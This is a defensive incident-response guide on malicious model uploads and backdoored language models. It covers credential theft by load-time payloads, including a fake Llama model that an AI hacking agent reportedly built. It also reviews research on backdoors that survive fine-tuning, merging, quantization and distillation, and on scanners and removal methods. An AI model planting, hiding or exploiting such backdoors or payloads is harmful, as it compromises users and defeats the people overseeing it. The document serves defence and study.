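| Instance metadata | A network address that only the server itself can reach | Temporary credentials for the server's cloud role |
| SSH key | The `~/.ssh` folder | Other servers, source code |
| Cluster service account | A token file that Kubernetes places in the container | The cluster's controls, sometimes its stored secrets |
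| Browser session | Cookie files on workstations | Sites where the user is logged in |

Credentials from the instance metadata service are easy to overlook. Programs on a cloud server can request temporary credentials from this service at an internal address, so they can use cloud storage without a stored password. Usually any program on the server can make this request, so a payload can steal credentials even if the server has no keys on its disk.

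An early case in machine learning came in December 2022, when an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's nightly test builds needed a package of the same name from PyTorch's own index, but pip gave priority to the one on PyPI. For about five days, people who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip received the attacker's version. According to the PyTorch team, importing the package ran a hidden program that collected environment variables, SSH keys, Git settings and up to a thousand files from the home folder. The program then sent this data out disguised as DNS lookups, which many firewalls let through.

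More recent payloads search more places. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes one that attackers put into Trivy, the company's free security scanner, in March 2026. On build servers that companies ran themselves, it searched more than 50 file locations and queried the metadata addresses. On build machines hosted by GitHub, it read the memory of the process running the job, which holds the job's secrets. The real scan then ran, so users saw the output they expected.

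The fake Llama model that JFrog found in November 2026 targeted model servers. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's 24 November post, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, JFrog concludes with high confidence that an AI hacking agent called ARTEX built and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. The payload read the Kubernetes token and the environment variables of the container's first process, which often include a service's passwords. It used a write token built into the code to save the results to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so the theft looked like ordinary use of Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the model was uploaded, the payload ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's OpenAI key and database password. A second model, five hours later, also searched for database and messaging software settings. JFrog found no data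 from a real victim.

### Working out the exposed set

The exposed set is every credential that was reachable from any host that loaded the bad revision, at any time during that host's exposure window. If $H$ is the set of those hosts, $W_h$ the window of host $h$, and $R_h(t)$ the credentials reachable from it at time $t$, then

$$E = \bigcup_{h \in H}\ \bigcup_{t \in W_h} R_h(t)$$

A host that only downloaded the files may not belong in $H$. The ARTEX model could run code through loader scripts, pickle files or a chat template. According to ThreatRoundup, recent versions of PyTorch block the pickles by default, and the Transformers library renders templates in a sandbox. A server with both protections, and with the remote-code option off, would not have run any of that code. The firm had turned that option on, so every host that loaded the August revision belongs in $H$.

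The exposure window can continue after the model stops running. One of the two malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 installed a `.pth` file, which Python processes every time it starts. Corgea (2026) points out that this file could run on machines that never used LiteLLM, long after PyPI had removed the package. Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's incident report gives about two and a half hours. LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package within a span of more than five hours may be affected. A responder should use the longest of these periods to find hosts that may be affected, and close each host's window only when the malicious file is gone.

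"Reachable" covers more than the secrets stored on a host. If a server's cloud role can open a secrets manager, everything in the manager was reachable too. If several engineers' home folders sit on one shared disk, a payload on a training server could read all their SSH keys. Credentials issued during the window also count, even routine replacements for older ones.

Suppose the firm's cache folders and deployment logs show these loads:

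| Host | First load of the bad revision | Credentials it could reach directly | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot servers | 12 August | Read-only hub token, serving role, cluster token, customer database password, help-desk key | 5 |
| Staff assistant server | 12 August | The same hub token and serving role, its own cluster token, document-search key, three internal tool keys | 7 |
| Training server | 20 August | Hub token with write access, storage key, four engineers' SSH keys, experiment-tracker key | 7 |
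| One engineer's workstation | 25 August | The same write token and storage key, one of the four SSH keys, source-control token, six browser sessions | 10 |

The counts add up to 29, but five credentials appear twice, so 24 are distinct. The serving role can also open a secrets manager with 11 entries. Two of those, the customer database password and the help-desk key, are already counted, so the other nine bring the total number of exposed credentials to 33.

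The June container image isn't on the list because it predates the hostile revision. The laptops with GGUF files aren't on it either, provided the engineers converted those files from the March revision. If the firm couldn't tell which revision each machine had loaded, it would have to start every window on the date of the hostile July revision and include every machine that had loaded the model since then.

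The firm probably can't tell which of the 33 the thief took. The Trivy and LiteLLM payloads both encrypted the stolen data before sending it, so even a full recording of the network traffic wouldn't reveal the contents. The official LiteLLM advisory, OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), therefore tells users to assume that any credentials available to the environment may have been exposed.

### The order of work

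1. Isolate each host in $H$ from the network.
2. Make a forensic image of its memory and disk.
3. Rebuild the host from trusted sources.
4. Revoke the exposed credentials, and issue new ones from a machine that never loaded the model.
5. End live sessions.
6. Search the audit logs for use of the old credentials, and for accounts or keys that an intruder may have added.

Revoking keys doesn't touch the infected host, so one person should start on it as soon as the network is cut, while another is still copying disks. The firm should wait to issue new credentials until the host is clean. If it puts a new database password on a server where the payload may still be running, that password is exposed too.

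A forensic image contains every secret that was on the machine. The firm should encrypt the image and limit who can open it, at least until the firm has revoked all those secrets.

### Why rebuilding is safer than cleaning

An adopter may be able to learn little about what a malicious repository ran. Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated an OpenAI model in May 2026, instructed users to run one of two scripts, according to HiddenLayer. The Python script displayed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and passed it to PowerShell. The attacker could replace that command at any time without changing the repository, so someone who reads the script later can learn that a machine fetched a command, but not which command it received on a particular day.

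The command HiddenLayer recovered led to a program that ran with Windows' highest privileges. It collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, SSH and file-transfer credentials, and screenshots. The command failed silently on Linux and macOS, so it probably stole nothing from those machines.

HiddenLayer also found that the malware did not set itself up to survive a restart and deleted its scheduled task seconds after using it. HiddenLayer still advises users to treat the system as fully compromised and to reimage it (wipe the disk and reinstall). The malware tried to switch off the Windows features that scan for hostile code and record what programs do, so a clean log from that machine would be weak evidence that it is safe.

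The Trivy attack provides a second reason. On developers' machines, the malicious program left a small script that checked a remote address for instructions. On 20 March the address led to a joke video, but by 22 March it was serving working malware. A responder who examined the script on 20 March could have taken it for a prank and stopped investigating.

Published removal instructions are still useful. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, lists the files, scheduled tasks and registry entries that one malicious program creates on three operating systems. But such a list covers only what researchers found in their samples, and this program could install others on command. Rebuilding a cloud server usually takes less time than proving it clean. Cleaning makes sense mainly for a machine that the firm can't replace quickly,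 and only if it holds no new credentials.

The firm should rebuild from an operating-system image made before 12 August or obtained fresh from the vendor. Settings can come from source control once somebody has read every change since that date. A full system backup from late August would also restore the payload. For containers, it is safest to replace the underlying server as well, because a container with broad permissions can alter that server.

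The number of people affected by privacy-filter is unknown, and its download count can't be used as a count of victims. HiddenLayer counted about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed two automatic patterns. This is strong evidence that likes were faked and weaker evidence that downloads were, though an attacker who bought likes probably bought downloads too. The Hacker News (2026) repeats the download figure and also suspects it was inflated.

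### Why a new secret doesn't replace the old one

"Rotate" covers two actions, issuing a new secret and revoking the old one. The thief keeps access until the old secret stops working, but a team under pressure tends to issue the new one first, because that keeps the service running, and may not get to revoking the old one.

| Credential | What ends it | What leaves it working |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access key | Disabling or deleting that key | Creating a second key |
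| Temporary credentials of a cloud role | A rule that refuses sessions issued before a given time | Shutting down the server |
| SSH key | Removing the public half from every server and code host | Generating a new pair |
| Kubernetes token | Deleting the pod it belongs to or, for older tokens, the stored secret | Restarting a pod that uses an older token |
| Hub token | Deleting it in the account's settings | Deleting the file that contains it |
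| Browser session | Signing out all sessions | At some sites, changing the password |

A common mistake is to delete the file containing an exposed credential without revoking the credential. GitGuardian (2026) reports that a separate compromise of LiteLLM in October began with an administrative key in a public repository. The file had been deleted, but the key was never revoked and still worked for more than four months. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) rechecked secrets that were valid when the company detected them in 2022 and found that 64 percent still worked four years later. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, but it checked the secrets directly, which is better evidence than a survey.

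The Trivy case shows what can happen when revocation is incomplete. On 27 February 2026, attackers used a flaw in Trivy's GitHub automation to steal the token of a service account called aqua-bot. Aqua's team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced credentials. On 19 March, the attackers used aqua-bot to publish a malicious Trivy release and to redirect nearly all the version tags of a companion tool to malicious code. The team removed these within hours. On 22 March, the attackers returned, published more malicious images and made internal repositories public.

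Aqua Security says the attackers kept their access because the March rotation was "not fully comprehensive", so some stolen credentials still worked. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the official vulnerability record, says that the team didn't revoke everything at once, and that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal new secrets as the team created them over a few days. The two accounts are compatible, and neither identifies the credential that let the attackers back in. Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, first reported that nobody had replaced the aqua-bot token, then corrected this. Jobs that depended on the token had failed six times in a row and then recovered, as they would if someone had replaced it. Proulx also found that a package-signing key from 2019 was still in use, although the release process wrote it to disk unprotected. The key can't be used to log in, but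 a thief could use it to sign packages as Aqua.

If the record is right about the mechanism, the order of revocation matters. Suppose token A can read the store where the firm will put its new token B. An intruder who still holds A can copy B when it appears, and will still have B after the firm revokes A. The firm should therefore revoke every credential that can read or create others before it issues new ones, even though some jobs will fail for a while. Here that means revoking the serving role's credentials, because that role can open the secrets manager.

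Missing just one credential is easy. If the chance of overlooking any given credential is $q$, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ still works is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a firm has 33 credentials to replace and a 2 percent chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one is about 49 percent. The firm can reduce this risk by testing every old credential from a clean machine after revoking it and recording that the service refused it.

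### How one theft led to others

LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning a version, and a malicious copy of Trivy stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) also cite the environment shared by all the build steps and the long-lived release credentials stored in it as causes. The security firm CloudSEK, quoted in Open Source For You, calls the chain "one unrevoked token, three tools deep". That fairly describes how it began, but better separation at LiteLLM could have stopped it at the second tool.

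Afterward, Dholakia and Jaff's team deleted or replaced every "impacted or adjacent" key, along with the maintainers' accounts. Including adjacent keys is sensible because nobody can be sure how far a thief's access extended.

In the wider campaign, a group called TeamPCP took 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organizations over five days in March, according to *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026). GitGuardian traces 118,829 dumps from build machines to 2,488 organizations. The figure of 434,000 affected pipelines in some reports is probably a count of files, since the stolen archive contains 433,909. CloudSEK describes its totals as reconstructed exposure, which doesn't mean that anyone used the credentials.

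### Which secrets to replace first

Both products are already off, so the firm can revoke credentials that only those products use, such as the two cluster tokens, within minutes and issue new ones days later. Ranking matters for credentials that other systems still need, because revoking those causes another outage until somebody updates every program that uses them.

SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security alerts, puts VPN credentials, cloud access tokens and API keys first. That is a reasonable default, but it ignores how long each replacement takes. If secret $i$ causes expected damage of $w_i$ per hour while it still works, and takes $t_i$ hours to replace, one team working through the list does the least total damage by going in descending order of

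$$\frac{w_i}{t_i}$$

This is a standard scheduling result. If secrets $i$ and $j$ are next to each other on the list, replacing $i$ first adds $w_j t_i$ of damage while $j$ waits, and replacing $j$ first adds $w_i t_j$ while $i$ waits. So $i$ should go first whenever $w_i/t_i$ is larger than $w_j/t_j$.

| Secret | Damage per hour | Hours to replace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-control token | $200 | 0.25 | 800 |
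| Storage key | $400 | 1 | 400 |
| Customer database password, which billing also uses | $500 | 4 | 125 |
| Experiment-tracker key | $10 | 0.25 | 40 |

Replacing the credentials in the order of this table results in about $3,200 of expected damage. Replacing them from most to least dangerous, starting with the database password, results in about $5,100, because the other secrets stay live during the four hours the password takes. The dollar figures are invented, and the firm's own would be guesses, but a rough estimate is enough to put the quick jobs early. Regardless of the ratio, credentials that can create or read others go first, for the reason above, and so does any credential that someone is already misusing.

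An automated check of which stolen secrets still work can help with the ranking, but according to GitGuardian's report, 46 percent of critical leaked secrets are of kinds that no validity checker covers, such as private keys and ordinary passwords. The firm shouldn't rank a secret lower just because a tool couldn't confirm that it works.

### Ending live sessions

A session cookie shows a website that someone has already logged in, so whoever steals it can get in without the password or second factor. HiddenLayer therefore advises users to treat browser sessions as compromised even if the browser never saved the password. The engineer's firm has to end the six sessions both through its central login system and within each application, because some applications keep their own sessions after the central one ends.

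The engineer then has to log in again from a different machine. The program that Satou analyzed can close the browser and erase its sessions on command while it records keystrokes, so that the attacker captures the passwords when the user retypes them. An instruction to "log out and change all your passwords" would also give the attacker the new passwords if the engineer followed it on the infected workstation.

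### Searching the audit logs

The search has to cover the time from the first load to the revocation of the last exposed credential, which is longer than the payload ran. A key stolen on 12 August could have opened the firm's storage in September, after the server was off. For the March campaign, Vectra AI (2026) recommends a 25-day search window, because a search limited to the 40 minutes when the LiteLLM packages were available would miss most of the exposure.

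The logs may show:

- an exposed credential in use from an unfamiliar address, or any use of the products' credentials after the products went offline
- new users, access keys, SSH keys or connected applications
- somebody reading many secrets in a short time
- changes to build scripts, published packages or stored models
- new repositories in the firm's own accounts. When its main route failed, the Trivy payload could upload stolen data to a public repository called `tpcp-docs` on the victim's GitHub account.

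The first sign that an attacker is using stolen keys may look harmless. SANS reports that TeamPCP used TruffleHog, a free tool for finding secrets, to test which stolen keys still worked. On Amazon's cloud, such a test usually appears as a single request to look up which account a key belongs to.

A search that finds nothing is only moderately reassuring. By default, Amazon's event history keeps 90 days of administrative actions and doesn't record who read individual stored files. Ninety days is enough for an exposure that began in August, but it wouldn't be if the hostile code had been there since March. Data stolen by ARTEX's method appears in network logs as traffic to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup suggests letting model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which requires a proxy that can read the requests.

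Intruders may also interfere with the response. Proulx found that the attackers used aqua-bot to delete the public discussion thread about the February incident. Later, 47 automated accounts filled its replacement with empty praise within 12 seconds. The firm should coordinate its response over a channel that can't be accessed with any exposed credential.

If the search finds an intruder's account on another server, the firm has to add that server to $H$, recompute the exposed set, and repeat the same steps for anything new.

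### When a backdoor leaves the credentials alone

If the report describes a behavioral backdoor in safetensors weights and the loading code is clean, loading the model exposed no secrets, so the firm can leave its hosts as they are and keep most of its credentials. The same applies to a poisoned chat template in software that restricts what templates can do. Düzgün notes that C++ programs such as llama.cpp render templates in an engine with no access to Python. ThreatRoundup warns that servers using plain Jinja don't stop templates from running code, so the firm should treat a poisoned template on those servers as a load-time payload.

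The firm should check separately whether the model used a credential and whether it revealed one. An agent's tools usually hold their own keys and act on the model's requests, so the model can misuse a key without seeing it. In that case replacing the key achieves little, and the firm should review the actions the tools carried out. The firm should replace any secret that appeared in the model's input, including passwords in system prompts and retrieved documents, because the model could have revealed it in an answer or in a request to an outside service.

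An agent with access to a command line needs the full procedure. For example, an agent that acted on the output of the timdedid models from the Malspark case would have given the attacker's script access to everything the agent's account could read. Because the models' trigger, the words "What is", is so common, the exposure window would start on roughly the first day of use.

A backdoor would therefore mean much less work for the firm than a payload would. The chatbot has no tools, so the firm would only have to check its prompts for secrets. The firm would also review what the staff assistant has done through the document search and the three internal tools since March, and look for passwords in the documents it retrieved.

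## Whether models built on a backdoored model can be kept

The payload in the July revision exposed the hypothetical firm's machines and keys, but a script can steal passwords without changing any weights. A load-time payload alone is no reason to discard a model if the firm can show that the weights are intact. The training server first loaded the hostile code on 20 August. If fine-tune A dates from the spring and its files still match digests that the firm recorded on another system before 20 August, the firm can keep it. The firm can't verify a model that the server trained or saved after that date in this way, because the payload could have altered the model before anyone computed a digest.

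A model whose weights are intact can still be compromised through the wrapper scripts and configuration files around it. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered the output of fifteen deployed models by editing only these files.

A behavioral backdoor is a harder problem, because the fault is in the weights and further training may not have removed it. Suppose the September report had instead described a trigger that somebody trained into the upstream model before March. The firm would have to decide what to do with three fine-tunes, a merge, a distilled model and the quantized files on three laptops.

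### What the experiments measure

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen behavior. They compare it with the false trigger rate, the share of ordinary inputs that produce the same behavior. Even if the attack success rate drops from 100 to 5 percent, an attacker who can send twenty requests can still expect one to work.

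*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) made many people pessimistic about removing backdoors. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the earlier paper found that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove backdoors from language models, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Later results are more mixed. Simple backdoors often fade with further training, but those designed to last usually don't.

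### Full fine-tunes

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted four kinds of backdoor in three small models. Each backdoor was meant to make the model give a fixed refusal, instead of classifying text as positive or negative, when a few trigger tokens appeared at the end of the prompt. They then trained the models on clean examples of the same task, and later on code and math problems mixed with some of those clean examples. The table gives attack success in percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, in that order.

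| Kind of backdoor | At release | After clean training on the same task | After code and math training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-word trigger | 100 / 46 / 87 | 70 / 0 / 4 | under 30 / 0 / 2 |
| Trigger optimized for attack strength | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 / 4 / 77 | 15 / 17 / 29 |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69 / 53 / 49 | 48 / 54 / 53 | 51 / 52 / 55 |
| Trigger optimized to survive training | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 / 100 |

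The result in the last row depends partly on the mixed-in examples. When Cui and colleagues left them out, attack success on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67 percent, and accuracy on the original task fell from 88 to 81 percent. Mixing in old examples is a common way to stop a model from forgetting what it could do, and here it also helped preserve the backdoor. All three models are much smaller than the firm's 8-billion-parameter model, so the exact figures may not apply to it.

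A backdoor's trigger can be the length of the input rather than a word, as in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where it made the model reveal its system prompt. The attack still worked about 40 percent of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated news-classification task. The fine-tuned model classified news with 91.55 percent accuracy, against 91.68 percent for one built on a clean base, so its ordinary test scores did not reveal the backdoor.

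Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning is itself the trigger, and *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) mentions an attack in which a harmless-looking model misbehaves only after someone trains it further. Fine-tunes A and B could therefore misbehave even if the upstream model passes testing, so the firm has to test each one.

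### Adapters

Fine-tune C still runs on the upstream weights, so it keeps the backdoor unless the adapter counteracts it, which is unlikely if the adapter's training data never contained the trigger. In another test, the closest to this case, Cui and colleagues froze part of Qwen2.5-1.5B during the code and math training. Attack success stayed at 100 percent, compared with 67 percent when they updated all the weights.

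An adapter can also carry its own backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRATK, an attack that fuses a malicious adapter with a useful one and keeps both the backdoor and the useful skill. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* presents an adapter that misbehaves only when the user has quantized the base model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a method that checks an adapter's weights for signs of tampering without running the adapter. These risks matter mostly for downloaded adapters. The firm trained fine-tune C on its own data, so the main problem there is the upstream model.

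### Merges

*Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes how a merged language model can inherit a backdoor from a single malicious source model, even though merging averages the models and so scales the backdoor down. *RogueMerge* (2026) tested backdoors and three other attacks on more than 170 merged models made with six merging algorithms, and found the attacks robust to changes in the merging settings.

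Testing each model separately before merging isn't enough to rule out a backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which merging several individually harmless models produces a backdoored one.

The firm's merge is a worse case than most of these experiments because the upstream model itself is backdoored. Both fine-tunes descend from that model, so averaging them doesn't dilute what they inherited. Averaging can even undo some of the fine-tuning. If two fine-tunes moved the weights equally far from the upstream model in unrelated directions, their average is only about 71 percent as far from it as either one. In principle, a backdoor that had faded in both could become stronger again in the merge. The firm shouldn't assume that the merge is safe just because fine-tune A passed its tests.

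### Quantized copies

Quantization doesn't reliably break backdoors, though some people have proposed it for that purpose because it changes every weight slightly. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. A backdoor in ShieldGemma 2, a content filter, still worked every time at both 8-bit and 4-bit precision, and one in PaliGemma worked 96 percent of the time at 4 bits. Quantization removed the backdoor from the other content filters the paper tested, but those models then failed on clean inputs as well.

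Reducing a model's numerical precision can make a backdoor attack work more often or less often. *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs* (2025) poisoned Llama-2-7B on a task that generates database queries, and found that the attack worked more often at 8 bits than at full precision and least often at 4 bits.

Quantization can also hide a backdoor from detectors. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five detection methods on models at several precisions. The methods found the backdoor in 2 of 10 experiments at full precision and in none of 10 at 8 bits, while attack success stayed above 90 percent throughout. The five methods come from work on classifiers, and four of them failed even at full precision, so this is weak evidence about newer scanners for language models.

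Some attacks make a model misbehave only after it is quantized. One, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, worked on three language models and nine types of GGUF quantization. The models looked harmless at full precision, but quantization raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, the rate of attacker-chosen content by 85.0, and the rate of refusals to harmless requests by 30.1. Testing only the full-precision model could therefore miss an attack that affects the GGUF version.

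Such attacks have weaknesses. In the tests of *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), the backdoored language models lost 4 to 7 points at full precision on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, a drop that a careful buyer might notice. The backdoors also carried over unevenly from one quantization method to another, and in the language models they almost disappeared under two 4-bit methods. This gives little reassurance to an adopter who doesn't know which method the attacker targeted.

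The GGUF files on the firm's laptops are the upstream model, so the firm should remove them when it removes that model. Any other model the firm wants to keep has to pass its tests in the exact format and precision in which the firm serves it.

### Distilled models

Distilled models have the best chance of being clean. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) distilled each of six backdoored Llama 2 models into a clean Llama 2 Chat 7B, using a public set of instructions. The six triggers included rare words, the phrase "Current year: 2024" and a mention of OpenAI. The backdoored models gave harmful answers to triggered prompts 10 to 93 percent of the time, and the distilled models did so less than 6 percent of the time. The instructions rarely contained the triggers, so the distilled models had almost no examples of the backdoored behavior to learn from.

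A backdoor can be designed to survive distillation. In one design, the trigger combines several everyday words that rarely occur together. Each word on its own slightly shifts the teacher's next-token probabilities, and the student learns to copy those shifts. In the main experiment, a Llama 3.1 8B model taught a 3B one. Attack success on students reached about 60 percent, against a baseline of roughly 10 to 20 percent for students of clean teachers. The backdoor could transfer even when the attacker had guessed the wrong training set.

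*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the student's training prompts do contain the trigger. The trigger was the string "tq", and the target response was a fixed refusal. Each student trained on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which (5 percent) contained the trigger.

| Teacher and student | Trigger at a random place: teacher, student | Trigger at the end: teacher, student |
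|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B to 0.5B | 96%, 16% | 100%, 95% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B to 1B | 100%, 47% | 100%, 97% |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 1B | 100%, 79% | 100%, 97% |

When trained on no triggered prompts, the students didn't respond to the trigger any more than to other odd strings. With 60 triggered prompts, the Qwen student hadn't learned to tell the end-of-prompt trigger from other strings. Llama and Gemma students learned the end-of-prompt backdoor about 90 percent of the time even without a backdoored teacher, when they trained on the same 150 triggered prompts with the refusal written in as the answer. An adopter therefore has to examine the training data as well as the teacher.

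The firm's laptop model learned only from the text of 40,000 contract summaries, without the teacher's probabilities, which should make it less likely to have inherited the backdoor. When Sumit and colleagues withheld the probabilities from the Qwen student, attack success with the end-of-prompt trigger fell from 95 to 62 percent. Although 150 triggered contracts would be less than 0.4 percent of the firm's data, they note that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. If the firm learns the trigger, it should search both the contracts and the summaries for it.

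A trait can also pass from one model to another through training data that never mentions it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that this worked reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and that researchers also found it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. The paper attributes the effect to adapter (LoRA) training, so full training may carry less risk. The effect also seems to require that the teacher and student share a base model, and the firm's laptop model and its 8-billion-parameter teacher do not.

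Ordinary-looking data from a teacher model can pass on what the teacher learned. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teachers on the questions of GPQA, a science test. Every student improved on the test, including students trained only on number sequences from the teacher. A filter that removes suspicious sentences from the training data wouldn't have caught that.

### Scanners that search for the trigger

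If the firm knew the trigger, it could test every derivative directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built a scanner that tries to recover an unknown trigger from the model itself. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor.
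2. Find strings that recur across those outputs.
3. Score each string by how it affects the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its answers less varied and change them sharply.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and measure whether the answers change.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that make a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it found 83 percent, compared with 77 percent for the BAIT scanner and 42 percent for ICLScan.

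These results are good, but they cover fixed trigger phrases in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner also assumes slightly less knowledge than an adopter would need in practice. For insecure code, the last step used a program that counts security flaws, so someone had to decide to look for them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defense and warns that it works best on triggers with a fixed response.

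The firm should scan the upstream model first, because that model learned the poisoned examples. Fine-tuning a derivative may have weakened its memory of those examples, which the scanner relies on, without removing the backdoor. The firm can then try any trigger it recovers on each derivative. The recovered trigger doesn't have to be exact, since parts of a trigger often work. In one small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

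In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler search on a much wider range of backdoors. They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behavior to worry about but has no clean model for comparison. Their search added each of about 24,000 random tokens to test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behavior appeared. In 28 combinations of model and attack, the real trigger ranked first 14 times and in the top three 17 times. Three search methods that were more sophisticated never found it.

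Their list always included the trigger, so this test shows that the ranking works, not that a defender would think of the right candidate. If the trigger is a single token, the firm could try the whole vocabulary. But a five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 128,000 has about $3 \times 10^{25}$ possibilities, and some triggers aren't strings at all. For example, one of their backdoors makes the model write negatively about a particular person whenever that person comes up.

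Many hits were also false. One model that labels messages as safe or unsafe was so easily misled that 97 percent of random tokens made it label harmful messages safe, so the trigger's first place in the ranking meant little. Hughes and colleagues removed most false hits by using a measure based on how the weights respond to each token. But even a false hit can be a reason not to use a model, because a model that misbehaves when someone adds a random token is fit for few uses.

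Scanners also do worse when an attacker trains a backdoor in an unusual way. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors were much worse at catching backdoors trained either more or less intensely than normal. Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors by training models to match a clean model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Hiding a backdoor this way can make it much less effective, but does not always. Backdoors that make a model's tone negative still worked about 68 percent of the time, excluding the largest model, which the training ruined. Backdoors that suppress refusals worked only about 9 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent without the disguise.

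### Detection from internal activity

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and look for the ones where the activations differ most.

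In one test of Haselhorst and colleagues' method, a model was backdoored to quote Voldemort in response to obsessive praise of Harry Potter. Triggered prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts close to the trigger scored 3.7. For a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the government and a policy question, triggered prompts scored 7.0 and close ones 3.7. The method also ranked prompts related to the trigger far above chance in other people's backdoored models. Microsoft's approach found only weak signs of memorized poisoned data on Haselhorst and colleagues' own backdoor, so the two methods may detect different things.

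The output is a ranking of suspicious topics, which a person has to read and follow up. In a discussion under *You can catch sleeper agents*, a post about the method, the developers agreed that it finds most hidden behaviors but also flags many harmless prompts. They had chosen a few groups of test prompts for being close to the triggers, which probably made the results somewhat better than a defender would get. The firm may still be well placed to try the method if its upstream model is a fine-tune of a well-known model that can serve as the reference.

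Other detectors monitor a model in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple probes on internal activations that separated triggered from ordinary behavior almost perfectly in known sleeper agents. The detector Cui and colleagues tried caught 99 percent of triggered inputs but also flagged 10 percent of clean ones. At 10,000 requests a day, that would mean about 1,000 false alarms, far too many for staff to read.

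### Removing the backdoor

Ordinary fine-tuning removes some simple backdoors, as the results above show, but not those designed to resist it. Pruning, which deletes parts of a network, also gives mixed results. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads or half of certain other layers. For backdoors that suppress refusals, this cut average attack success from about 21 percent to 10 or 7 percent, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For backdoors that make the tone negative, pruning half of the parts cut success from 46 to about 26 percent. Pruning 90 percent raised it to between 61 and 81 percent, even though the models then did no better than guessing on general knowledge.

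More targeted methods do better in some tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that adversarial training applied to internal activations improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, but doesn't guarantee it in general. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that identify triggered prompts almost perfectly. Switching off one of these doesn't necessarily stop the behavior, but switching off some of the other features did. Finding those features required knowing the trigger, so this method could help the firm only after someone had published the trigger.

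For backdoors that appear after quantization, *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) treats the harmful change as a direction in the weights and subtracts it. On one image classifier at 8 bits, attack success fell from 97 to 0.1 percent, and accuracy fell from 93 to 90 percent. On another classifier at 4 bits, 9 percent of attacks still worked. Image classifiers are much simpler than language models, so these results are at best an encouraging sign for language models. *AGENTQ* (2026) warns that quantizing a model again after repairing it at full precision can reactivate the backdoor.

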